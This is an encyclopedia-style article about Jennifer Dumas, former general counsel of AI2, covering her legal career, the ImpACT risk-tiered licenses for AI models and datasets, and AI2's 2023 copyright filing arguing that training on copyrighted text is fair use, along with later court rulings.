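# Jennifer Dumas, general counsel of the Allen Institute for AI

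## Legal career and appointment at AI2

Jennifer Dumas is a technology lawyer and a former general counsel, or head lawyer, of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. AI2 builds language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download, along with the training text and code. Dumas ran the institute's legal affairs while it was working out the terms for those releases. Her documented involvement runs from the summer of 2023 to early 2024 and covers the ImpACT licenses, whose terms depended on how risky AI2 judged a model or dataset to be, a letter on copyright that AI2 (2023) sent to the US Copyright Office, and the research papers on the dataset Dolma and the language model OLMo. She has since left for a commercial software company.

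### AI2 and what it publishes

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up AI2 (now styled Ai2) in 2014. On its *About us* page, the institute lists openness first among its values and commits to "sharing everything we make". It has 501(c)(3) status, a US tax category for charitable, scientific and educational organizations, and says in its *Privacy Notice* (2026) that all its activities fall under those purposes.

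AI2 is small next to the companies that lead the field, with roughly 200 staff in early 2026, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Ali Farhadi, then the chief executive, counted more than 300 released models and other components, with over 33 million downloads. Much of the institute's money comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, which belongs to the Allen family of organizations. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia also back a $152 million, five-year project to build open models for science. Farhadi became chief executive in July 2023, so the work that bears Dumas's name falls within his first year. When he left in early 2026, the board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that a nonprofit struggles to pay for model research at the largest scale, but that work on OLMo would continue.

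AI2 is easy to confuse with the Allen Institute, a separate bioscience institute in Seattle whose fields include brain science, cell science and immunology. Jody Allen's roles add to the confusion, since she co-founded and chairs the Allen Institute and also sits on AI2's board. The Allen Institute has its own legal department, and its staff profile *Meg McClellan* is about its general counsel. McClellan joined in 2021 after more than twenty years as the top lawyer of an atmospheric research organization. None of Dumas's biographies mention a post at the Allen Institute.

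A few terms recur in AI2's releases. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called model weights. During training, the model predicts the next word in a text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely, a process repeated a huge number of times. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model, or train it further for another purpose, without involving its developer. The pretraining corpus is the large body of text used in the first and longest stage of training. AI2's corpus, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An artifact is any such component that a lab has released, such as a dataset or a set of weights.

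### Why a release needs a lawyer

Copyright lets the author of a text or program stop others from copying it. The Turing Way, an open handbook on research practice, describes intellectual property as a limited monopoly, under which the holder can either prevent a use or license it. A license is the holder's permission, usually with conditions. If a lab posts code online without a license, the lab keeps its exclusive rights, and a cautious university or company will not build on the code. A lab that wants people to use its work therefore has to choose license terms.

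The simplest choice is a permissive license, a standard text that allows almost any use, including commercial use, and usually requires the user to credit the source. Apache 2.0 is a common one for code and model weights, and ODC-BY is its rough counterpart for data. Other licenses have use restrictions, which forbid particular applications.

AI2 relies on its licenses more than an ordinary AI company does. A company that keeps its model weights on its own servers and sells access to them can change its terms or cut off a customer who breaks them. AI2 lets people download the weights. A mistake about what to release, or on what terms, is close to permanent because copies end up on machines AI2 knows nothing about and the Apache license is irrevocable by its own wording, unless the user brings a patent suit. AI2 doesn't negotiate with the people who download its models, and most of them never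 write to the institute, so the license is their only agreement with it.

Releasing the corpus is harder still because a pretraining corpus consists mostly of other people's work, some of it under its own licenses and some of it containing personal information. ODC-BY covers the rights in the collection itself but does not grant permission for the individual documents. Before choosing a license, someone has to judge whether the institute may copy and republish the material at all.

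AI2's job advertisements give a fair idea of what this work involves day to day. *Legal Counsel*, which had an application deadline of April 30, 2026, describes a lawyer who works on an artifact from data curation through model training and release planning to the period after release. The duties include preparing data and open source licenses and writing playbooks for releasing artifacts, and candidates need experience with privacy law and with rules such as the EU's AI Act. *Contracts Counsel*, an older AI2 advertisement from about December 2024, is much closer to ordinary business law. It lists vendor contracts and nondisclosure agreements first, and the review of open source licenses for AI projects further down.

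The legal team had two lawyers and a contracts manager when AI2 posted the older advertisement, and three lawyers and a manager by the spring of 2026. That is very few people for hundreds of artifacts, which is presumably why the newer post includes creating processes "to streamline AI releases".

None of this gives a lawyer a veto. The 2026 advertisement requires guidance that balances the institute's priorities, its nonprofit mission and the law, but does not specify who makes the final decision. *Dolma* (2024) credits Dumas as one of four people who led most of the research and policy-making on licensing and release, which also suggests that the work was shared.

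### From Paul, Weiss to Chef Software

Dumas received her law degree from the University of Oregon in 1998, according to her profile at Seattle University School of Law, where she is an adjunct professor. The same profile lists a bachelor's degree in international studies from the University of Washington in 2002. One of the years is probably wrong, since American law schools normally require a bachelor's degree first. 2002 is more likely to be the error, because every count of her years in practice fits a start around 1998.

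Dumas began her legal career in the New York office of Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, a large corporate law firm. Her biographies all agree on this, but three of them share whole sentences, including a joke about not being able to sleep without sirens outside the window. These three are the Southern California Linux Expo's *Jennifer Dumas* and the biographies from PLI (the Practising Law Institute, which runs courses for working lawyers) and NACD (the National Association of Corporate Directors). They most likely come from one text that Dumas supplied herself, so they count as a single account of her career.

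The Linux Expo's version dates from her time at Chef and is the only one that covers the years after Paul, Weiss. It lists her as global contracts lead at Avanade, an information technology consultancy, where she handled complex commercial agreements, and then as general counsel of B-Line, a financial services company. It gives no dates for either post.

From B-Line she went to Chef Software in Seattle, where she became vice president of legal. She was the company's chief legal adviser from its first commercial deal through seven years of fast growth. Chef started in 2008 as Opscode and made configuration management software, according to Wikipedia's *Chef Software*. Engineers use such software to describe in code how a server should be set up, and the program then sets up any number of machines to match and keeps them that way. Investors valued the company at $360 million in September 2015.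 A year later, Chef (2016) said that more than half of the Fortune 50 used its software.

Chef licensed some of its software commercially and some as open source. Its *Online Master License and Services Agreement* (2014) covered Enterprise Chef, a commercial product, and customers had to accept all the terms before downloading or using the software. By late 2016 the company's flagship was Chef Automate, and it also offered two open source products, Habitat for automating applications and InSpec for writing compliance rules as code. A lawyer at such a company drafts and negotiates terms for paying customers and also handles the legal side of code that anyone may copy for free.

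In April 2019 Chef announced that it was going fully open source. Readers were unhappy with the news in *Chef becomes 100% free software* (2019), a thread on the Linux news site LWN. One of them, who used Chef to manage about 80 servers for the mapping project OpenStreetMap, thought that because Chef still controlled its trademark, the Linux version Ubuntu would have to rename or drop the copy of Chef it distributed. Nothing connects Dumas with the decision, and she may already have left the company. The software company Progress bought Chef in 2020.

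### Talks on open source law

Dumas's traceable talks were all panels at the Southern California Linux Expo, an annual open source conference. The first was on January 22, 2016, at the end of a day of *Open Source Legal Training* that counted toward California lawyers' required continuing education. Earlier sessions that day covered license compatibility, patents, trademarks and recent copyright cases. Dumas then joined Heather Meeker, Eileen Evans, Richard Fontana and Pamela Chestek for *Open Source The Future of Technological Development*, a panel on how open licenses, open patents and open access get around the limits traditional copyright places on technical work.

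Dumas returned on March 9, 2018, for two panels in the *Legal & Licensing* track. In the morning Chestek, a trademark specialist, led *Explaining The Importance of Trademarks in The F/OSS World to Engineering & Executives* ("F/OSS" is free and open source software). The panel was about explaining to colleagues who are not lawyers that a company still owns its name when it gives its code away. After lunch Tennille Christensen led *Making Licenses Understandable to All*, which covered how a legal department should explain open source licenses to engineers, how those licenses interact, and what goes wrong when the two teams fail to talk. The program gives the subjects of these sessions but not what Dumas argued.

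### General counsel, and after

PLI describes Dumas's position at AI2 as "the executive leader in charge of all legal affairs". Her institutional biographies don't include her bar admission or the date she joined AI2, but she was general counsel by August 2023, when the institute first released Dolma. The Linux Expo credited her with nearly twenty years of experience while she was at Chef, and PLI credited her with over twenty once she was at AI2. Counting from 1998, she probably joined AI2 between the late 2010s and the summer of 2023.

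PLI and NACD both publish speaker-style biographies of her as AI2's general counsel. NACD's version updates her experience to "over 25 years". Both biographies are out of date, and neither organization links its biography to a named course or event or gives a date, so the subjects she covered for them are unknown.

By late 2026 Dumas no longer held the post. Her Seattle University profile lists AI2 among her former employers and her current job as Senior Lead Counsel, Commercial, at Apollo.io. The profile is undated, but its mention of nearly thirty years of legal work suggests it was written around 2026. None of these biographies includes the date she left AI2 or the name of her successor.

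Apollo sells software for sales and marketing teams, built around a database of contact details. *Senior Lead Counsel, Commercial*, an Apollo advertisement for a job with the same title as hers, lists more than 270 million business contacts in the database and over 500,000 client companies. Dumas works on customer agreements, helping the company close deals faster while controlling the legal and commercial risk. This is closer to her work at Avanade and Chef than to clearing a dataset for public release. But Seattle University describes her as a frequent speaker on open source licensing and artificial intelligence, as well as contract drafting and start-up law.

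## The ImpACT licenses of 2023

In August 2023 AI2 introduced the ImpACT licenses, three licenses for AI models and datasets, with Dumas as project lead. All three forbid the same uses, among them military weapons and predictive policing. They differ in how freely users may share the material, which depends on whether AI2 has rated it low, medium or high risk. The capital letters in the name stand for impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency, which the institute claims as its values.

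### From a hackathon pitch to a license

According to GeekWire's coverage of the launch, the idea came from Alvaro Herrasti, a researcher on AI2's PRIOR team, who pitched a "software license for the common good" at the institute's 2022 hackathon. GeekWire names Dumas as project lead but does not explain how the work passed from him to her. Her role is unsurprising, since a license is a contract and she was in charge of AI2's legal affairs. People from the ethics and research sides of the institute also worked on the design, including research scientist Jesse Dodge.

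By then AI2 had ties to people who wrote licenses of this kind. In March 2023 it hosted a legal hackathon with BigScience, a research collaboration that had built the language model BLOOM; the RAIL Initiative, which promotes "Responsible AI Licenses"; and Hugging Face, a website where labs publish models and datasets. The call for participants, BigScience and AI2's *BigScience & AI2 Legal Hackathon* (2023), asked law students to spend about 50 hours each on research: sorting existing use restrictions into a taxonomy, writing legal definitions of technical terms, and studying how artists and writers might assert rights over training data. The call does not mention Dumas or a new AI2 license.

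In its August newsletter, AI2 (2023) presented the licenses as something institutions could do while they waited for regulation, which takes time to establish.

### How the risk rating works

AI2 bases its licenses on the harm an artifact could do, whereas most licenses are written for a type of thing, such as software or a database. Dumas told GeekWire that in looking at licensing "we sort of flipped how we thought about it". A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rates each artifact, and the rating determines which of the three licenses applies. GeekWire gave the example of a set of public data and a set of health data. Under existing licenses, a lab might release both on the same terms, although the health data could do far more damage if misused.

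AI2 used the system for both datasets and models. It released Dolma as a medium-risk dataset, and Hugging Face also hosts a model that users can download only after accepting the medium-risk license. Paloma, an AI2 dataset for testing language models, is rated low-risk. To access it on Hugging Face, users must share contact details and accept the low-risk license, although some of its subsets have their own terms. The licenses contain no test for distinguishing medium risk from high risk, so a user who disagrees with a rating cannot check it against the contract.

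The ImpACT licenses do not cover code, which AI2 planned to keep releasing under permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0. AI2's own hosted services, which people use through a website or another program, also have separate terms. The licenses still apply to a user who offers an AI2 model through their own website, because the licenses count a hosted service as distribution.

The table follows the summary that AI2 published alongside the legal texts. A "derivative" is anything a user builds from an artifact, such as a filtered copy of a dataset or a retrained model.

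| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the artifact and build on it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share the original artifact | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Share a derivative | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Complete a Derivative Impact Report | Before release | Before release | Not applicable |

The conditions on sharing are mostly meant to keep the restrictions in force when the material is passed on. Whoever shares it must forbid the same uses in an enforceable agreement with the next user, credit AI2, keep existing copyright notices and explain what they changed. None of the three licenses forbids commercial use as such.

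Ownership also depends on the rating. AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) lets users own what they build as long as they comply with the license. The *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) reserves all rights in derivatives for AI2, so a lab that improves a high-risk model can't own or publish the result.

### Forbidden uses and public reports

The list of forbidden uses has six entries:

- military weapons, including nuclear weapons
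- military surveillance, including research on it
- publishing machine-generated content without a clear label
- live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- fully automated decisions with no human involved, a ban that AI2 later softened
- predictions in justice, policing, immigration or asylum, such as whether a person will commit a crime

AI2 also "expects" users not to submit a model's output as their own academic work, but lists this separately from the bans. The bans are essentially the same in every tier, so a high-risk rating prohibits users from distributing the material but doesn't forbid any additional uses.

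Before releasing a derivative, its maker fills in a short form, called a Derivative Impact Report, about what the derivative is for and how they developed it. GeekWire reported that the reports would cover intended uses, funding sources, energy consumption and the origin of the data. AI2's own summary describes a less demanding form that takes a few minutes and covers basics such as a name, an email address and the intended use. The maker then posts the answers where anyone can read them for free, for instance next to the model's documentation. AI2 does not promise to check the reports and describes them as good-faith self-reporting.

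People may be reluctant to disclose where their data came from if a competitor could use the disclosure in court. The licenses therefore end the rights of any user who sues someone over information in that person's report. This only deters people who hold an ImpACT license and want to keep it, so GeekWire overstated the protection when it called the clause a liability exemption. For example, a novelist with no license could still sue if she learned from a report that a lab had trained on her books.

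AI2 also uses publicity to enforce the licenses. A user who breaks the terms has 30 days after AI2's notice to fix the breach, after which AI2 can end the license. If the breach involved a forbidden use, AI2 may also post a prominent notice that the user violated the restrictions and lost their rights. Because the reports are open, outsiders can notice when a model does something its maker never declared and tell AI2.

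Dumas told GeekWire that the innovative part of the project was the "safety measures and decision points" built in throughout development. The rating and the report both fit that description because each makes someone consider possible uses before a release.

### A model trained on Dolma

In the autumn of 2023, a university lab that wanted to train a language model on Dolma and publish the weights would have been subject to version 1.0 of the medium-risk license. The Hugging Face user maike8888 reproduced that version in full in *hongxi*, a proposed change to Dolma's files.

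The lab would first fill in a form on the *Dolma* dataset page, giving a name, institution, location, email address and intended use, and tick a box to accept the license. Access was then automatic. The lab could train its model and use it internally, as long as it avoided the six forbidden uses.

Publishing a model triggers the license's conditions on derivatives if the model counts as a derivative. AI2's summary lists a model trained on any part of AI2's data as an example of one. The license itself is less clear. It defines data derivatives as modifications of the data and works that count as derivative under US copyright law, and it was unsettled whether model weights are a derivative work of their training text. A cautious lab would follow the summary, even though AI2 tells readers to rely on the full legal text.

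Before release, the lab completes a Derivative Impact Report and posts it with no paywall or login. The lab has to pass on AI2's list of forbidden uses, so it can't publish the weights under plain Apache 2.0, which forbids none. It needs a license that includes the list, and it has to provide a copy of AI2's license, the attribution notice and a statement of how it changed the original artifact. It can't distribute a copy of Dolma with the model, so anyone who wants to inspect the training text has to go to AI2 and accept the terms there.

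If a police department later used the published model to predict who will commit crimes, it would be breaking its agreement with the lab, so the lab would probably be the first to act. If the lab broke the terms and did not fix the problem within 30 days of AI2's notice, AI2 could order it to delete Dolma and stop using the model. Version 1.0 also required a lab in breach to sign the model over to AI2, a severe penalty for something like a missing report, given what it costs to train a language model.

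The lab would also carry most of the copyright risk. AI2 does not warrant that the data is free of infringement, and the license requires users to defend AI2 against claims that their use of the artifact violated someone else's rights.

### What version 2.0 changed

AI2 issued version 2.0 of the licenses on January 8, 2024. Comparing the medium-risk license from version 1.0 with the low- and high-risk licenses from version 2.0 gives a fair picture of the revision, although some differences may be due to the risk tier. Where the two later licenses agree with each other but differ from version 1.0, the revision is the more likely cause.

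The clearest change is to automated decisions. Version 1.0 forbade any made without human involvement, which could cover a spam filter as well as a system for refusing loans. Version 2.0 allows them if the user does "the requisite diligence" and adds safeguards against harmful outputs and malicious uses, following industry best practice.

AI2 also gave up some of its power over existing users in version 2.0. Under version 1.0, it could change the terms on its website with immediate effect and treat continued use as consent. Now the terms a user accepted at download continue to govern that download. A user who loses the license must stop using only the derivatives that violate the list of forbidden uses, rather than all derivatives as version 1.0 required.

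The low-risk license of 2024 has a lighter reporting duty than the medium-risk license of 2023. Users can send AI2 the intended uses in any written form, and need only make a good-faith effort to publish them. Unlike the 2023 license, it has no clause handing derivatives to AI2. Both differences may simply reflect the lower risk rating.

### Comparison with the RAIL licenses

Use restrictions in AI licenses are older than ImpACT. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor and colleagues urged developers to license their tools only to people who agree to use them appropriately. Developers could do this at once, through rights they already held. RAIL licenses put the idea into practice, and the makers of BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted them.

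The best-known type of RAIL license is OpenRAIL. *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* describes it as allowing free access, reuse and sharing of derivatives, provided the restrictions carry over. AI2's low-risk license is similar but adds a reporting duty. The medium- and high-risk licenses are stricter because they stop users from passing on the original, which an OpenRAIL license never does.

RAIL licenses also come in separate versions for models, source code and applications. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argue for separate versions because each type may need its own conditions and a developer might want to restrict a model but leave its code open. AI2 describes its licenses as "artifact-agnostic", but it also makes an exception for code, so in practice the term applies only to data and models.

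McDuff and colleagues also compared the clauses of seven licenses. ImpACT was the only one with no clause against harassment or the exploitation of minors. It did forbid military surveillance and live biometric policing, which most of the others did not. AI2's list deals mainly with the conduct of states and institutions, and less with one person abusing another with a chatbot.

Dumas told GeekWire she hoped others would adapt the license and "use their own value judgments". AI2 planned templates so outside developers could use the licenses. She also thought licensing by risk could work beyond OLMo, "possibly even outside of AI".

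McDuff and colleagues thought this kind of variety was risky. If every lab edits its own list, users can't easily tell what each license allows, and a project that combines several components may have to follow the strictest of their licenses. They recommended letting developers choose from a fixed menu of clauses. This seems more practical for small labs, few of which have a lawyer to adapt a contract like AI2's, though it leaves less room for the local values Dumas had in mind.

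RAIL licenses have since become less common relative to ordinary open source ones. In January 2024 they covered 24% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, or 41,700 repositories. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) later put their share at 12.1%, against 61.5% for open source licenses. The number of RAIL-licensed models still rose to nearly 80,000, because the total number of models had grown so much.

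### Objections

The first complaints were about the word "open". When Dolma appeared, critics found too many clauses in its license and argued that the dataset was open but not open source, according to The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejects any license that restricts the field in which people may use a program. The free software movement likewise puts the freedom to run a program for any purpose first among its four freedoms. A ban on military use meets neither standard.

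Dodge had told GeekWire that AI2 wanted "to be as open as possible", partly because companies were using public research without sharing their own. The license did not fit that aim well, since a researcher could download Dolma but could not give a colleague a copy. AI2 seems to have accepted at least the practical side of the complaint. Its *Making a switch* announced in April 2024 that Dolma was moving to ODC-BY because users needed "a more flexible license". A license selection guide on one of AI2's websites lists two ImpACT licenses alongside pieces arguing that licensing is the wrong tool for AI risks.

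On Dolma's Hugging Face page, a user named hac541309 raised a narrower objection about the dataset's contents. In a thread titled *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, the user asked whether AI2 could redistribute Wikipedia under the ImpACT MR license at all. Wikipedia's license, CC BY-SA, lets anyone copy and adapt the text but requires adaptations to stay under the same license. The user also pointed out that Project Gutenberg's books are in the public domain, and that adding value to such a book does not create a new copyright in it. The thread contains no reply from AI2.

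The data sheet for *Dolma* confirms the facts behind the question. It lists Wikipedia's text as CC BY-SA and describes the Gutenberg books as unprotected by US copyright. Together with Wikibooks, these sources supplied 8.4 billion of roughly 3,084 billion tokens, under 0.3% of the corpus, and anyone could get the same text from the original sites without AI2's terms. But the medium-risk license made no exception for them. AI2 could argue that its terms covered the collection and that users had agreed to them by contract. That argument works reasonably well for the public-domain books but is less convincing for Wikipedia, because CC BY-SA forbids people who share the text from adding their own restrictions. The user also cited a US law against fraudulent copyright notices, but this point is much weaker because the law requires fraudulent intent and AI2 had listed the source licenses openly.

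Enforcement is the hardest problem. Contractor and colleagues warned in 2020 that anyone who chooses this kind of license must be ready to enforce it through legal channels. McDuff and colleagues found in 2025 that tools for tracking compliance were "severely lacking". Scanning software can detect that a project contains licensed code, but it is much less useful for finding out what people do with it, and small organizations may struggle even to learn who is using their models. ImpACT's public reports help only when people fill them in honestly. Someone planning a forbidden use could enter a harmless purpose in the access form and download Dolma immediately. AI2 conceded in its 2023 letter to the Copyright Office that such terms are hard to enforce.

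## The 2023 filing on copyright and AI training

That concession takes up a few lines near the end of AI2's *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments*, a fifteen-page letter dated October 30, 2023. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, had asked for public comments on generative AI. AI2 was still building OLMo when it replied.

Dumas signed the letter as general counsel, along with seven others: Ali Farhadi, the chief executive; David Atkinson and Crystal Nam, lawyers at the institute; Nicole DeCario, its director for AI and society; and the researchers Chris Callison-Burch, Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini. They wrote as a group and did not indicate who drafted which parts, so no passage can be attributed to Dumas alone.

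The signatories acknowledged that "much or most" of AI2's training data "consists of copyrighted works", because copyright attaches automatically to any original text once someone has written it down, including an ordinary web page. Dolma had more than five billion documents, and nobody could find all the authors and ask permission. AI2 was relying on fair use for material without a suitable license.

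### Fair use and the four factors

Fair use is a US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. The Copyright Act lists four factors, and judges weigh them together case by case:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the user took
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

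A developer sued for copyright infringement normally has to prove fair use. The signatories wanted the Copyright Office or Congress to affirm that training on copyrighted material is "presumptively fair use". The copyright owner would then have to show why a particular developer's training was not fair use. Only Congress could make such a presumption binding on courts, since judges don't have to follow the Copyright Office's reading of the law.

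The argument rests on two rulings from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, the defendants had scanned millions of library books without permission to make them searchable. Google also showed short snippets around the search term. The court ruled that both projects were fair use.

On the first factor, the court had called a full-text search database "a quintessentially transformative use", meaning that it served a new purpose instead of replacing the books. The signatories thought the same of training and endorsed a 2019 argument by OpenAI that training is even more transformative than building a search engine. But a language model writes text that people may read instead of a book, while a search engine points them to the book. The signatories also called creative expression irrelevant to the purpose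 of training. This is hard to accept, since a model that learns to predict the next word learns from an author's phrasing as well as the facts.

The filing omits a recent case that is less helpful to its argument, the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision of May 2023. *Warhol* requires courts to weigh a commercial purpose against how different the new use is, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

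The signatories wrote little about the second factor, because the HathiTrust court had found it of limited use once a purpose was transformative. On the third, they accepted that training copies entire works, but cited the Google court's finding that complete copies were "literally necessary" for the search to work. They also cited the law professor Matthew Sag's idea of "non-expressive use", in which software analyzes a whole text but almost none of the author's expression reaches the public.

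They also pointed out that filtering had cut the data for OpenAI's GPT-3 from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, just over 1% of the original. That figure doesn't help much, because the third factor concerns the share of each work that someone copies. If a novelist's whole book passed the filter, all of it was copied, however much other text was removed.

On the fourth factor, the signatories argued that training doesn't reduce an author's sales. They said the training files are a poor substitute for the original because they have lost its layout, diagrams and sometimes its reading order, and that training itself doesn't show any of the text to the public.

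This defense works better for a company with a private corpus than for AI2, which had put its corpus online so that outsiders could examine it. A publisher could accept that training is fair use and still object to AI2 distributing copies of its articles. The signatories said little about that objection except that the files are awkward to read.

### Extra questions about outputs

The second recommendation concerns what a model produces. The signatories considered the four factors a poor fit here, because a developer can't predict everything a model will write. They proposed two further questions: whether the developer had taken enough care to prevent infringing outputs, and whether it intended the outputs to compete with the copyright owner. Several things would count in a developer's favor:

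- honoring opt-outs, such as a website's robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers what to leave alone
- distributing training data only in a form that people can't read
- releasing the model or data under a responsible AI license with enforceable bans on illegal and unethical uses
- removing duplicate documents, which makes a model less likely to memorize them
- building the model mainly for research or nonprofit use
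- refusing requests for copyrighted characters, and warning users that outputs may infringe

AI2 would have scored well on much of this list because it was a research nonprofit and had its new ImpACT licenses. It would have scored badly on the item on unreadable data, since it published Dolma largely so that people could inspect it.

Opt-outs are less straightforward than the list suggests. Most of Dolma came from web pages crawled between May 2020 and June 2023, but Google's robots.txt setting for AI training dates only from September 2023. Publishers who used it couldn't affect copies that others had already made. The signatories also rejected opting out by adding a "NoAI" tag to a Creative Commons license. They said the tag doesn't change the license and only causes confusion. They may well be right as a matter of contract law, but the tag is still a clear sign that the author objects.

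The signatories wrote that for licenses like AI2's "there is no clear or agreed method to enforce such restrictions". They thought going to court would not do enough to deter or reduce harm, and they called for work on other mechanisms without naming any. Dumas signed the filing about two months after the ImpACT launch. Their admission about enforcement also weakens the second recommendation, which gives credit for a license only if its restrictions are "meaningful and enforceable".

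They left open who should be liable when an output infringes. It could be the user, the company running the service, whoever trained the model, or all of them.

### Could AI2 have trained on open text alone?

Another option was to train only on text that needs no fair use defense. The signatories called training solely on "non-copyrighted" material "untenable" and said it would put the United States behind other countries. They cited a tally by Sewon Min and colleagues, who had found 228 billion tokens of such text, about 7% of the 3,084 billion in Dolma. They also argued that models improve with more data and that a narrow corpus could make them more biased.

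Only about 31 billion of the 228 billion tokens in that text are labeled public domain, mainly court decisions. The rest, such as Wikipedia and open source code, is copyrighted but openly licensed, so "non-copyrighted" is the wrong word for it. A developer who follows the license terms has permission to use it and doesn't need fair use.

The tally also understated how much open text existed. According to the same letter, Dolma contained 430 billion tokens of code under open source licenses, nearly twice the supposed total for all open text. But that code alone would not have made a good general-purpose model, and in 2023 nobody had shown that a much larger and more varied open corpus was possible.

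Kandpal, Lester and colleagues came close to doing so in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). Soldaini, who had signed the letter, was a co-author. The group gathered about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, parliamentary debates, patents, old books and transcribed videos. The corpus was about nine times the size of the one Min and colleagues had built. To guard against "license laundering", where someone reposts a protected work under a license they had no right to give, the group dropped sources whose license information it didn't trust.

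It then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a filtered version of the corpus. The first, Comma v0.1-1T, was trained on one trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training compute, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did well on exam-style knowledge questions and coding, but less well on tests of common sense.

The second model, trained on two trillion tokens, tests AI2's claim more directly because it was compared with a version of OLMo. Kandpal and colleagues found it competitive with OLMo, Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model, all trained on unlicensed text. It did especially well at coding and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

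This evidence has limits. The group ran short of text and repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Almost two-thirds of the raw corpus is code. Personal blogs, hobbies and sports are scarce, which probably explains some of the common-sense results and lends some support to the signatories' worry about variety. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests, but no open corpus of that size was available for a fair comparison.

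In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the data, the group trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on Common Pile data outscored those trained on the three other openly licensed collections on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, scored highest on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model scored highest on the two tests of academic knowledge.

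"Untenable" was therefore too strong for a model of OLMo's size in 2023, though the word may still be accurate for the largest commercial models. AI2 had another reason to prefer open text. As Kandpal and colleagues point out, unlicensed material makes a dataset hard to share, and the Pile, an earlier public corpus, had already been the subject of copyright takedown notices.

### Rulings and official positions since 2023

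US judges have mostly accepted the signatories' view of the first factor for generative models. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on it in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup described training on books as "transformative—spectacularly so", and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria called it "highly transformative".

Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about market harm. Chhabria worried that people would use language models to flood the market with competing books, even if no single output copied anything. Under this theory, known as market dilution, developers would usually have to pay for training data. Meta still won because the authors who sued had barely argued the point. Alsup saw no such harm and, according to the business news site PYMNTS, compared the complaint to objecting to "training schoolchildren to write well".

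Market dilution is the most serious challenge to the letter's fourth-factor argument. The signatories had treated harm as sales lost to copies, and relied on a passage in *HathiTrust* under which no economic harm from transformative uses counts. They understandably missed the dilution theory, which by Chhabria's own account had never decided a case.

The Copyright Office moved toward Chhabria's view in its report on generative AI training, which counts competition from new AI-generated works in the same genre as a possible market harm. The office released a prepublication version in May 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article that considers this view of harm unconstitutional, quotes the office as calling it "uncharted territory". AI2 had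 asked the office for a presumption of fair use, which is hard to reconcile with such a broad view of harm.

*Bartz* also exposed a gap in the letter, because AI2's analysis of the four factors doesn't address how a developer got its copies. Alsup held that Anthropic's use of pirated books to build a general library was not fair use, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The lawyer Alan Walter (2026) writes in *The Justice Department Says Congress Should Decide AI Copyright. It's Already Deciding* that the settlement didn't decide whether training on lawfully acquired books is legal. The *New York Times* and other publishers also accuse OpenAI of taking web articles from behind paywalls or against a site's terms.

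The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. On September 29, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves of the Third Circuit upheld a 2025 ruling against Ross, a start-up that had built a legal search engine. Ross had trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the research service Westlaw. The search engine answered questions with passages from public court opinions rather than generating text, and Ross hoped customers would use it instead of Westlaw.

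That makes *Ross* a weak guide to a case about OLMo, but part of the court's reasoning matters for the letter. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court distinguished *Google Books* because Google's search tool served a different purpose from the books. The court also rejected Ross's claim that it needed the headnotes, since Ross had about ten million free opinions to work from: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The letter's signatories had also relied on necessity. If developers can train a good model on openly licensed text, a copyright owner could cite the Common Pile as proof that they had a choice. Developers could reply that open text is still not enough for the best models.

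On September 1, 2026, a few weeks before the Ross appeal ruling, AI2's position gained its most powerful supporter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) urged the New York court hearing the publishers' case against OpenAI to treat training as fair use. The department separated training from outputs, as AI2 had, and drew heavily on *Google Books*. It called Chhabria's reasoning on market harm "deeply flawed" and said the Copyright Office's similar view deserved no deference. It also warned that if developers had to pay for licenses, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford to train models, an argument that would appeal to a nonprofit of AI2's size.

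AI2 wanted new factors, but the department argued that existing law already protects training and that any wholesale rewriting of copyright principles is a job for elected representatives.

The filing does not bind the court, and it may not reflect a settled view across the government. Fischer and Flynn reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that it surprised key agencies. Sag, whose work the signatories had used, wrote in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the department had mostly got it right.

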